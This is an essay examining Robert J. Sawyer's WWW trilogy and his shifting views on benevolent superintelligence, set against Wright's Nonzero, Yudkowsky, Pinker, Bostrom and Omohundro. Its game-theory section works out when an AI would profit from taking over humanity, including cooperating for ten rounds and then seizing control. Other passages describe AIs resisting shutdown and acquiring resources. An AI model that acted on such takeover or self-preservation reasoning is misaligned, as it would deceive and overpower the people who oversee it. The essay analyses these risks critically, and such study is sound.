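# Robert J. Sawyer's argument that a superintelligent AI could be benevolent

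## What Sawyer claimed, and how his view of AI changed

Robert J. Sawyer is a Canadian science fiction writer who has written 26 novels. According to his website, he is one of only eight writers to have won the Hugo, the Nebula and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award for best novel. In his WWW trilogy, published between 2009 and 2011, he argued that a mind far more intelligent than ours need not be hostile to us and might have good reason to help.

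### The trilogy and its terms

In the three novels, *Wake* (2009), *Watch* (2010) and *Wonder* (2011), the World Wide Web becomes conscious. The resulting mind, Webmind, arises without a designer from billions of lost data packets bouncing around the internet, according to an April 2011 review in the Canadian magazine The Walrus. Caitlin Decter, a teenage mathematician blind from birth, receives a retinal implant that gives her sight and, as a side effect, lets her see the structure of the Web's data streams. Her presence on the Web helps wake Webmind, and she then helps it absorb everything on the Web and grow steadily more intelligent.

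In *Watch*, the world finds out about Webmind. It has cleared email of spam as a goodwill gesture and pledged to work to increase the "net happiness of the human race", but the US National Security Agency tries to destroy it anyway. Caitlin, her physicist father and her mother, an economist and game theorist, help Webmind defeat the attack. The government's reasoning comes from the Pandora Protocol, a document co-written by Colonel Peyton Hume, an air force expert on AI. According to the protocol, an emergent AI will probably become more sophisticated from moment to moment and may soon be impossible to contain, so unless the government can isolate it completely and at once, "terminating the intelligence is the only safe option". Webmind's goodwill does not answer this argument, because the concern is loss of control, which applies even if the AI is not hostile.

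Webmind is a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Whether such a mind would have reason to help people depends partly on whether the two sides are in a zero-sum or a non-zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two people want the same parking space. In a non-zero-sum game, of which trade is the standard example, both sides can gain or both can lose, depending on what they do. Sawyer's novels draw on game theory and on the idea, which the journalist Robert Wright popularised in *Nonzero*, that cooperation benefits both sides in non-zero-sum games.

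A mind that helps us because, and only as long as, helping serves its own goals is cooperating conditionally. That falls short of benevolence, which means valuing the good of others for its own sake. The two can look the same for years, and the difference shows only when helping stops serving the mind's own goals. The Machine Intelligence Foundation for Rights and Ethics, a non-profit in Washington State, gave the trilogy an award for its portrayal of people and machines in "a cooperative peer relationship". That phrase, from the citation reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Intelligence*, would fit either kind of mind.

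In the summer of 2010, DiChario asked Sawyer whether people and machines could live together, in *Robert J. Sawyer*, an interview for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. Sawyer distinguished "reciprocal cooperation", to which some theorists reduce all human kindness, from "actual altruism". He thought a mind without our evolutionary history might have actual altruism, so he hoped for more than cooperation that benefits both sides.

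### From warning to hope, 2000–2011

Ten years earlier he had held nearly the opposite view. In 2000 the computing pioneer Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, arguing that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI threatened humanity's existence. Sawyer discussed Joy's argument in a *Globe and Mail* article that The Walrus later quoted. He thought Joy was "absolutely right" about AI. He argued that machines more intelligent than we are would have no reason to want to be our slaves, and that "thinking computers pose a real threat to the continued survival of our species." He concluded that the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed its risks, but that a superhuman AI was too dangerous to pursue.

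In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the same year in a series about the coming millennium called "Y3K", Sawyer (2000) expected humanity to develop AI within a century and asked what constraints, if any, we would build into it. He worried that if intelligence can emerge in a sufficiently complex system without anyone putting it there, ambition and desire might emerge the same way in a sufficiently intelligent one. He sketched two outcomes for the year 3000. In one, AIs have supplanted the humans who created them, and not even uploaded copies of people remain. In the other, which he called more appealing "at least to us", people have crafted their AIs carefully, and these servants do the farming, manufacturing and recycling while humans pursue art and philosophy.

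By the time of *Wake*, Sawyer had started to suspect that his own profession was prejudiced. He told the *Ottawa Citizen*, in remarks that appear in Gizmodo's *Computers Smarter Than Humans Are Inevitable This Century, Says Sawyer*, that science fiction had spent fifty years teaching people that computers are inherently evil, from HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to the *Matrix* and *Terminator* films, and that writers, including himself, had to take the blame. His first novel, *Golden Fleece*, was a homage to *2001* with a central computer called JASON. With the trilogy he wanted "a new synthesis", in which people keep their individuality, humanity and freedom without being the most intelligent beings on the planet.

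Sawyer was also addressing a different question. In 2000 he asked whether anyone should build such a mind, and said no. In the *Citizen* interview he treated the arrival of something brighter than us this century as inevitable and asked how to make that work in our favour. Someone can consistently oppose building such a mind and still be hopeful about the outcome if one arrives, so his view changed less than it appears to have.

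Sawyer did partly change his mind, though, most clearly about what emergence implied. In 2000 he saw it as the source of the danger, since a machine might acquire ambition that nobody gave it. In the interview with DiChario, he treated it as a reason for hope. He said the notion that superintelligent machines would want to subjugate us was questionable, "especially if consciousness can be an emergent property", because a mind that simply emerges has no "Darwinian engine" driving it. He did not explain to DiChario why ambition could not emerge along with consciousness, though he had warned ten years earlier that it might.

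### How strong the claim was

The publicity for Sawyer's view was sometimes bolder than his argument. On 15 September 2010 he gave a public lecture at the University of Texas at Dallas called "Forget About Killer Robots". Sawyer (2010) announced it on his blog with a subtitle about how humanity "will continue to prosper" after superintelligent machines arrive. He was more careful in interviews that summer. He told DiChario that the trilogy portrays a way in which we can survive superintelligence with our humanity and dignity intact, and added, "I don't say we will, but we might". In *Robert J. Sawyer*, an interviewer for the magazine *Lightspeed* asked whether he believed that any future AI would be benign or thought the *Terminator* future more likely. Sawyer picked out the word "any" and replied that of course he did not believe that, and that "it'd be foolish to take that position".

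Sawyer claimed only that humanity could survive the arrival of a superior intelligence, which films and novels had assumed was impossible. One coherent story in which we survive would be enough to support that claim, but it wouldn't show how likely survival is, and he gave no odds in either interview. He also acted as though the danger was real. The Walrus noted in its review that he sat on two advisory boards of the Lifeboat Foundation, a Nevada organisation that was raising money for "Friendly AI" in case a superhuman AI wiped us out.

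He also had a reason for writing the books that doesn't depend on how likely a kind superintelligence is. He told Lightspeed that without a "positive blueprint", the negative one becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Locus' *Robert J. Sawyer*, from January 2011, he called his trilogies "optimistic roadmaps for the future". One could accept this reasoning and still think the optimistic route unlikely, since a society might benefit from picturing the outcome it wants, particularly if that outcome is hard to reach.

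Sawyer says "might", but Webmind speaks as if the matter were settled. At the end of *Watch* it declares that evolution "was built on violence", that consciousness makes it possible to transcend this, and that it had itself emerged while "avoiding the cold logic of genes". But Webmind is a character whose life depends on whether people believe it, so its account of its own motives is unreliable. Its good behavior in the plot isn't independent evidence either, because Sawyer decided that it would behave well. He told DiChario that he works out his arguments first and then finds the characters and plot twists to support them. In the closing pages of *Watch*, Webmind also welcomes a world in which its "countless eyes" see everything, because it believes a lack of observation allowed genocides and hate crimes. Nothing Sawyer said in these interviews commits him to that view.

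The last book, *Wonder*, complicates matters further. The Walrus's reviewer, a physicist by training who had once worked at an NSA laboratory, thought the first two volumes portrayed the government scientists unfairly. He pointed out that a reader need not be a militarist to find the Pandora Protocol compelling and that Sawyer had made much the same case himself in 2000, and he asked why Sawyer was now arguing it so badly. *Wonder* partly satisfied him. Hume becomes more strident in it and acts on his own when the president hesitates. But as Webmind develops and picks up cues from the world around it, the reader glimpses several paths it might take, some of them ugly, and Hume begins to sound more reasonable. The reviewer concluded that "it could have gone either way", with Hume and Caitlin as two sides of an unfinished debate. This is one critic's reading, and he came to the book with some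 sympathy for Hume's side. But it fits what Sawyer was saying in his own voice, and he told Lightspeed that *Wonder* was the hardest book he had ever written and that he had agonised over it.

### After the trilogy

For some years Sawyer's view stayed close to that of the novels. In *Looking Forward*, a 2013 keynote address at McMaster University, he described the trilogy as a reply to William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. He saw Gibson's vision as pessimistic and closed, with hackers and corporations in control, and his own as optimistic and open, with power passing to individuals everywhere. He still thought it reasonable to expect machine intelligence to overtake ours between 2005 and 2030, the range that the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge had proposed in 1993. He was more guarded about the idea that the machines would then improve themselves so fast that they left humanity behind within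 days or hours, which he described as what "the singularitarians would have us believe".

Sawyer also expressed scepticism in the address. He repeated a message from his 1999 speech at the Library of Congress, that science fiction's central advice is to look at new technologies "with a skeptical eye", and said that most writers in the field "don't trade in utopias". Two years before the address, he had told Locus that his own trilogies "are utopian!" He seems to have believed both things and emphasised one or the other depending on the occasion.

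In 2016 Sawyer was still making the hopeful case. In *An Interview with Robert J Sawyer (Starmus)* (Bliss, 2016), conducted at a science festival in Tenerife, he complained that fiction offers three futures with AI, in which it wipes us out, subjugates us or assimilates us. He said all of these goals come from our own psychology and the four billion years of evolution behind it. He now added an economic argument to this biological one. AI comes from "an economy of abundance", where two people who want to read the same document don't have to take it from each other, because a copy costs nothing. This is a good example of a situation that isn't zero-sum, but it only covers information, and an AI also needs things that can't be copied, such as electricity. Sawyer himself said that an AI could live forever "as long as it's kept having resources, power, and so forth".

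Sawyer was critical of actual AI products by November 2024, when he complained on his blog that Google had become "dangerous" because it put AI answers above links to reliable sources. The post, which was still up the following summer, gave the example of a list of Canada's ten largest cities that included two places that had stopped being cities in 1998 (Sawyer, 2025). His complaint was about accuracy and had little to do with superintelligence.

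The interview he gave two months later did concern advanced AI, and it shows the sharpest change in his recorded views. In *2025 Futurism with Sci‑Fi's Scion* (Kai and Sawyer, 2025), he said that we are "racing headlong" into releasing general artificial intelligence, meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities, and that he could not see the justification for it. He said that no species before ours had willingly created something that could usurp it, and remarked that the dinosaurs never took a vote to make way for the mammals. He could see no motive beyond "the short-term buck", and he was especially suspicious of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had at first presented itself as altruistic and transparent.

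Jorah Kai, the interviewer, then asked him roughly the same question the trilogy raises, whether a truly benevolent AI would govern better than democracies that favour corporations. Sawyer replied that nobody has found an ideal system for governing human beings, and that leaving the job to "a black box is absurd". His reason was that people cannot audit neural networks, the type of program behind current AI, because no one can trace how they get from input to output. On this view, even a benevolent AI is unfit to govern if no one can check that it is benevolent. He did not say that such an AI is impossible, or that it would turn on us. He wanted AI to relieve people of drudgery, as a dishwasher does.

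He also told Kai that he was working on a novel called *Cassandra Dreaming*, after the prophetess of Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. He said his colleagues in science fiction had warned about self-aware, self-motivated machines for nearly a century, and now Altman was proposing to build them. Around the time of *Wake*, he had blamed their stories for prejudicing the public against AI. *Cassandra Dreaming* has not yet been published. His May 2026 novel, *The Downloaded 2*, is about uploaded human minds.

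He could hold both his 2010 and 2025 positions without contradiction. His hopeful argument concerned a mind that emerges "spontaneously", the word he used to both DiChario and Bliss, with no maker and no assigned purpose. The systems he attacked in 2025 have makers, and their motives were what he distrusted most. But he did not draw that distinction for Kai, and if it is the right way to reconcile the two positions, his argument for a benevolent Webmind never supported trusting the AI that companies are building.

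## Why cooperation can pay, and when it stops paying

Sawyer's argument that cooperation is beneficial, unlike his hope for a mind without aggression, does not depend on how the AI came into being. If an AI gets more of what it wants by working with people than against them, it has a reason to cooperate even if a company built it for profit. The best-known statement of the general idea is Robert Wright's *Nonzero* (1999), which applies it to the whole history of life.

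### Wright's thesis

Wright argues that biological evolution and, later, human culture keep creating situations in which both sides can gain, and that organisms and societies grow more complex by taking advantage of them. In an interview excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Zerosum vs. Non-Zerosum Games*, he says that most real situations are a mixture of zero-sum and non-zero-sum.

One of Sawyer's historical examples is the Shoshone people's use of large nets to hunt rabbits. Working a net required a division of labour, so the chance of a shared gain produced a new kind of social organisation. But hostility also played a part, according to a Carnegie Endowment summary of his argument, because a common enemy gives the members of a society a reason to cooperate. This is less encouraging for relations with AI, since people and AIs might be the two hostile camps.

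According to *Our Non-Zero Future*, notes on one of Wright's talks, the game theorist Thomas Schelling told Wright that honest communication never makes sense in a zero-sum game. Wright thought this explained why information technology has driven social complexity, because it lets people play non-zero-sum games over greater distances.

He considers today's interdependent global society "so probable as to inspire wonder", a phrase that *Game theory and human destiny* (Rule, 2008) quotes from the book's website. But he thinks life could now become remarkably better or remarkably worse, according to *Multiplying NonZero*, a Metanexus review of the book.

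In an exchange with Wright in Slate, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted even the trend toward greater cooperation. He argued that natural selection favours whatever helps organisms replicate, including better weapons as well as better cooperation. He expected global cooperation to level off where its benefits balance the pleasures of not cooperating, such as having more than the neighbours.

Pinker's objection applies with more force to AI than to human history. Wright may be right about the last few thousand years, but people in that period needed other people, and his thesis doesn't show that humanity and a superintelligence would go on needing each other. When they would cooperate depends on what each side gains and loses, and *Nonzero* doesn't help much with that. A review for the Independent Institute remarked that Wright has little to say about game theory itself. Fourmilab (2003),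 in a much ruder review, complained that the appendix on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has an error in its main table of results.

### Game theory in Sawyer's novels

Sawyer told The Walrus that the trilogy's themes included "game theory and altruism". He did not mention Wright there, and Wright does not appear in the opening chapters of *Watch*. Their ideas are similar, but no direct debt is documented. The two writers also share vocabulary. In a 2017 interview for the fan site File 770, Sawyer told Carl Slaughter that humanity was headed for disaster unless it moved "from zero-sum thinking to win-win thinking", though he was talking about people, not AI.

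Robinson (2014), in *Games, Minds, and Sci-Fi*, a paper for a conference in Sawyer's honour, points out that the villain of Sawyer's earlier Neanderthal trilogy is also a game theorist. The villain treats social life as a zero-sum contest and so concludes that he should wipe out the cooperative Neanderthals. His mathematics may be sound, but he is wrong to assume that the game is zero-sum. Robinson contrasts him with Caitlin's mother, Barbara Decter, who has "a more humane view" of what game theory implies.

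In the opening chapters of Sawyer's *Watch* (2010), though, Barbara warns her daughter, Caitlin, that even if Webmind isn't dangerous now, it might become so. Caitlin replies that it is far more likely to turn out peaceful and kind with her family as its mentors than with soldiers or spies trying to control it. When Webmind asks for help in learning to see pictures, Caitlin wants to say yes, partly because of the precedent a refusal would set. "Is that how this relationship should begin?" she asks. She is thinking about a long series of dealings in which the first move affects all the later ones, a situation that game theorists describe with a simple model.

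### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated. In the version in Inference's *At Lunch with Freeman Dyson*, a detective questions two suspects, Alice and Bob. Alice reasons that if Bob informs on her, informing on him will cut her sentence from six years to three, and if Bob keeps quiet, informing will get her out today, so she should inform either way. Bob reasons the same way, and they serve three years each. If both had kept quiet, they would have been left with misdemeanours.

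If both sides cooperate, each gets the reward, R = 3 points. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the other side gets S = 0. Defecting therefore earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose an AI and humanity play round after round, and humanity cooperates until the AI defects, then never cooperates again. How the AI should play depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. A low δ can mean that the AI is impatient or that the game may well end soon.

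- Cooperating in every round is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 2/4, or 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 14. At δ = 0.3, defecting is worth about 5.4 and cooperating about 4.3. An AI that cares enough about the future will therefore cooperate even with people it doesn't care about at all.

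The result assumes that people notice when the AI defects. Colonel Hume, the AI expert in *Watch*, doubts this. When a colleague says that Webmind has only chatted pleasantly with a teenage girl, he answers that "you have no way of knowing that that's all it's doing". An AI that could cheat forever without being caught would collect 5 a round, worth 50 at δ = 0.9. But even fairly weak detection can make cheating worse than cooperating. If people catch each act of cheating with probability q, and stop cooperating once they do, constant cheating is worth (5 + 9q)/(0.1 + 0.9q). With these payoffs, that is less than the 30 from constant cooperation whenever q exceeds 1/9.

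It also matters that neither side knows when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, that round is like a game played once, so both will defect in it. Then nothing either side does in the round before can affect the last one, so both will defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hume's case for killing Webmind while people still can is somewhat similar, since he thinks its present goodwill may not last.

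### When takeover pays

In the ordinary repeated game, the AI has to keep playing against an angry opponent after it defects. A superintelligence might instead be able to remove the human player. Suppose it gets T = 5 in the round when it takes over and then earns an amount D alone in every later round.

At δ = 0.9, takeover is worth 5 + 9D and cooperation is still worth 30, so takeover is better for the AI once D exceeds 25/9, or about 2.78. The AI would therefore take over even if it then got slightly less in every later round than the 3 it gets by cooperating, because the large gain in the first round would outweigh those losses.

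The AI's patience no longer protects people as it did. As δ approaches 1, the threshold for D rises towards 3 but never passes it. If the AI can earn 4 a round alone, the more it cares about the future, the more it gains by taking over. At δ = 0.9, takeover earns 41 and cooperation earns 30. At δ = 0.99, the totals are 401 and 300.

The risk of failure does protect people. If D = 3 but takeover succeeds only 80% of the time, and failure is worth 0 because people shut the AI down, the attempt is worth 0.8 × 32 = 25.6. Cooperation wins again. The chance of success that the AI needs falls quickly as D rises:

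| What the AI earns per round alone (D) | Value of a certain takeover | Chance of success above which takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | Takeover never pays |
| 2 | 23 | Takeover never pays |
| 3 | 32 | 94% |
| 4 | 41 | 73% |
| 10 | 95 | 32% |

The AI can also wait. Suppose that takeover is too risky today but will be certain to succeed in ten rounds, when D will be 4. At δ = 0.9, cooperating for ten rounds and then taking over is worth about 33.8, more than cooperating forever (30) or attempting takeover now (25.6). During those ten rounds, the AI would behave exactly like one that meant to cooperate forever.

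The payoffs are textbook values and nobody has measured D for a real AI, so the thresholds themselves mean little. But with other payoffs, too, conditional cooperation lasts only while the AI expects to do worse without people or thinks an attempt to remove them is too likely to fail.

### Why Webmind needs people

Webmind would do very badly alone, because it runs on the internet and people run the power stations, cables and routers. *Sawyer*, a reader's account of the trilogy by Wyrd Smythe on the blog Logos Con Carne, describes Webmind as more fragile than humanity, since an infrastructure collapse that people could survive would kill it. If its D is close to 0, takeover is worth about 5 and cooperation 30, so Webmind has a strong reason to cooperate even if it isn't kind.

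Webmind also lacks creativity, according to the same account, and finds human creativity the only truly interesting thing in existence. This could give it either of two reasons to cooperate. If Webmind uses human ideas to get other things it wants, people are valuable to it only until it finds a better source of ideas. If it enjoys human creativity for its own sake, it would be worse off without people however powerful it became. The second reason is much more secure, but it depends on what Webmind happens to value, which game theory takes as given. Robinson credits Webmind with "a Kantian ethical system", which would give it reasons to treat people well that don't depend on payoffs.

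Webmind's practical dependence on people is less secure, as *Watch* shows. At first Webmind can read only text. Caitlin explains to her parents that it needs help because it has no access to computing resources, "at least not yet". Her friend Dr. Kuroda, the scientist who gave her sight, writes converters for it overnight, and by morning it can look at any still image on the Web. It has also learned Japanese. This cooperation left Webmind needing people for one thing fewer, so successful cooperation can slowly raise D.

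In Sawyer's epilogue, as Smythe tells it, Webmind is still confined to the Earth's network after billions of years, while humanity has spread to the stars with other machine intelligences. An author can make an AI's dependence on people permanent, but a real superintelligence might build robots to maintain its power stations and design its own chips. We also can't safely assume that AI will always lack creativity. In June 2026, while talking about his latest book, Wright mentioned that AI had already proved mathematical theorems that no human had managed to prove.

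### Comparative advantage and its limits

One reply to this objection is that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. David Ricardo made this point about countries in 1817, and economists call it comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 1,000 units of research or 100 repairs, while a person can do one unit of research or one repair. The AI gives up ten units of research for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five units of research per repair, the AI gains five units and the person gains four, even though the AI is a hundred times faster at repairs.

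Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, answered this in a September 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He accepts Ricardo's theorem but points out that it assumes the weaker party continues to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but people sent them to glue factories because that work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

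In the example above, suppose that the person does ten repairs a day. That saves the AI 100 units of research, of which it gives the person 50, so it is 50 units better off than if it had no dealings with the person. But the person needs food, land and energy. If the AI could take those resources and use them to produce 200 units of research a day, it would lose by leaving the person alive, even if the person worked for nothing.

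Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence with a whole solar system to use wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth, even if it could do so easily. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for us and lose almost no light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with some $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't necessarily pay just because he could easily afford it. Offering him a biscuit in exchange wouldn't help either if he could buy biscuits more cheaply elsewhere.

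This seems right about trade, but it shows that the AI would take the sunlight only if the AI also places almost no value on human survival. If it gave our survival even a billionth of the weight of everything else it could do with the Sun, it would be worth leaving the gap. Yudkowsky thinks we should not expect even that much by default, but that is a claim about the AI's goals and needs a separate argument. His scenario also concerns an AI that has already enclosed the Sun. An AI that still depends on human electricity is in a very different position, and people may have some say in how quickly it gets from one stage to the other.

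### What Wright now says about AI

Wright himself does not conclude from *Nonzero* that a superintelligence would cooperate with us. In June 2026 he published *The God Test*, about AI as a turning point in the history of life. In an interview about the book on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he treats it as an open question whether we will manage to build a superintelligence that we know will treat us well and with which we can have "a win-win relationship". He used to dismiss Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI takeover but now finds it hard to rule out completely.

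Wright applies the logic of *Nonzero* mainly to relations between countries. The repeated game above treats humanity as a single player who notices defection and responds to it, but people belong to rival states and companies, and an AI could gain by making deals with some against others. Wright's more immediate worry is that some of the worst dangers, such as an AI-designed pandemic or a self-replicating hacking program, cross borders, so no government can protect its people from them through national policy alone. All countries can lose or gain together, which makes this a non-zero-sum game in his sense.

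A race to superintelligence weakens the incentive to cooperate. Wright discusses a point from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a third author. If two nuclear powers both believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, the one that is slightly behind has a strong incentive to act first, possibly with a military strike. This is so even if the belief is false. In the terms of the takeover example, each side thinks that D is enormous for whoever wins, and neither can count on another round if it loses.

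Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the democracies must win the AI race with China. Wright called that a "suicidal ideology" in an interview with Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI that goes far beyond*). Wright wants international governance of AI instead, which for some purposes might mean only an agreement between the United States and China. He expects monitoring to be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, and thinks formal inspections will need support from "organic transparency", by which he means the knowledge of another country that comes from being fully engaged with it and on good terms.

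Sawyer is also wary of his own remedy. He prefers "global governance" to "world government" because he wants power to stay as decentralised as possible. If a single authority controlled AI and became totalitarian, no rival state would be left to oppose it.

Rozenshtein objected to Wright that even the most hawkish officials would like to cooperate with China if they could, but that they lack the institutions to do so safely. Wright agreed that the change he wants is very large, and he had no detailed design to offer. He argued that it has to start with people getting better at seeing how their own country looks from outside. When he spoke to Lichtenberg that month, he found some hope in renewed talks between the United States and China on AI safety and in the Trump administration's decision to review powerful AI models, an idea it had mocked under Biden.

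## Whether intelligence brings good goals

Sawyer's second argument concerns what a superintelligent mind would want, whatever it stood to gain from us. He gave it most fully in his 2010 interview with DiChario, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Most human nastiness comes from natural selection, in which our ancestors competed for millions of generations to survive and reproduce.
2. A mind that emerges spontaneously has no such history.
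3. So we have no particular reason to expect it to be hostile.
4. It might even be truly altruistic, since it has no selfish genes to prevent it from wanting others to do well.

The last step relies on a theory that Sawyer does not fully endorse. He told DiChario that our genes make us incapable of wanting good things for others unless we hope to benefit, "or so the theory goes".

The Lifeboat Foundation had reasoned similarly. According to The Walrus, one of the foundation's analyses rated an AI that turns on its creators as the least likely kind of AI disaster. The foundation argued that aggression, jealousy and even the drive for self-preservation are products of evolution, so an AI would have them only if someone deliberately programmed them in.

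Steven Pinker made a similar case in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but only because natural selection is competitive.

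Pinker doesn't take Sawyer's third step. He expects AI to be a technology like any other, which engineers will test and adjust, and he doesn't suggest that it will care about us. If goals are separate from intelligence, as he assumes, a very intelligent mind is no more likely to be kind than cruel, so he has no reason to expect it to care.

### From "not hostile" to "benevolent"

A mind that isn't hostile could be indifferent. To conclude that it would be altruistic, Sawyer has to assume that conscious minds are altruistic by default and that natural selection suppressed this in us. He gave DiChario no argument for this assumption, and natural selection may well have produced both our kindness and our cruelty.

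Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue this in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from enemies, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model. Imagining another person's experience isn't fully separate from having our own, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI can't predict people this way, because it doesn't start with a brain like ours.

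*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* makes a related point about honesty. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, but a small set of genes can't contain a complete guide to lying. Genes that produced real friends were a simpler solution. The paper admits that biologists have no complete theory of how this happened. But even if its details are wrong, Sawyer can't blame natural selection for our vices without also crediting it with some of our virtues, such as parents' love for their children, which is about as clearly evolved as any trait.

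Like Sawyer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that an AI would have no evolutionary history, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, seeing this as a reason to expect less fellow feeling. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he points out that an alien from an intelligent social species might be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind, he argues, need not care about any of these things.

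### How Sawyer's two arguments conflict

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Sawyer's case for cooperation. A repeated game gives the AI a reason to cooperate only if it wants the payoffs and cares about getting more of them later. An AI with no evolved drives might not care if people switched it off, in which case they couldn't deter it with that threat. It might also want nothing that people could offer.

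A truly altruistic Webmind would help us without any reward, so Sawyer doesn't need game theory to explain why it would help. Game theory applies if Webmind has ambitions of its own, but then its unusual origin hasn't made it selfless. Sawyer drew this distinction himself, but he didn't explain to DiChario how one mind would come to have both kinds of reasons.

Webmind resists when the National Security Agency tries to destroy it. This needn't mean it is selfish. Even a perfectly altruistic Webmind would have a reason to survive, because it can't make anyone happier once it is gone. Minds with much worse goals would also have a reason to survive, because they can't pursue those goals once they are gone.

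### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A superintelligence could therefore apply all of that skill to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

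The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold very complicated goals, for example, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a thought experiment in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that he and others edited. Suppose an alien credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The strong form of the thesis is that a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake faces no difficulty beyond working out how to make them.

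In *Orthogonality*, from the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of making tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family wouldn't stop making them because cubes are boring. They argue that for any mind that could work out how to make cubes for payment, there is another possible mind that would act directly on the same calculations, without needing payment. This second mind might understand morality better than we do and "ace a written exam on ethics", and still do whatever produced the most cubes.

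People often become kinder as they grow wiser, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* that this is a fact about some humans and need not hold for an AI. People who reflect on their values judge them by other values they already have. If an AI that wanted to make cubes considered caring about friendship instead, it would decide against the change because it would lead to fewer cubes.

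Webmind's intelligence explains how it can rid the world of spam, but not why it wants to increase the net happiness of the human race. Sawyer gave it that goal, and he could have written an equally intelligent Webmind that wanted to collect prime numbers.

The exact goal matters too. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Miles Brundage quotes Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, who says that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Webmind promises to increase *net* happiness. If it took this literally, it could make some people miserable whenever others gained enough.

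Pinker thinks stories like Armstrong's are self-refuting, because an AI clever enough to rewire brains would be clever enough to understand what we meant. He is probably right that it would understand, but the cube-maker also understands ethics, and that understanding doesn't change what it does.

None of this rules out a benevolent superintelligence. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states that possible AI designs include nice AIs as well as AIs that make paperclips. The article contrasts the thesis with claims of inevitability, such as that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, or that every AI will come to value all sapient life. Sawyer's claim that a superintelligent AI might be benevolent is therefore compatible with the thesis, which doesn't indicate how likely a Webmind is.

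The pessimists rely on separate claims about engineering to argue that bad goals are likely. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods tend to produce strange goals that nobody intended. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with them that superintelligence carries a significant chance of human extinction, but he thinks people might be able to design one that is "humble, cautious, and multilateral".

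### Instrumental convergence

Even a mind that only wants to count sand might be harmful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he posted in 2007 and published in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

His example in *AGI-08 Talk*, a short presentation of the paper, was a chess robot, which he said would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it will try to stop them. It can also play more and better chess with more computing power, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself.

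Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is more cautious. He argues that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. His examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

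Bostrom didn't like the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns, not because they have a drive to do so, but because not filing would interfere with other things they want. An AI could likewise try to survive without fearing death, because being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals. So the Lifeboat Foundation may be right that an AI wouldn't have our instinct for self-preservation, and still be wrong to conclude that it wouldn't resist being shut down.

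The main weakness in Sawyer's third step is that natural selection is only one source of dangerous behaviour. A mind that never went through it could still come to behave dangerously by reasoning about how to achieve its goals.

The thesis has limits, though. Bostrom says that an agent may not find it worthwhile to seek more resources if it has no easy way of getting them or if its rivals are equally powerful. The final goal also matters, since an AI that valued human lives for their own sake wouldn't take resources that people needed to live.

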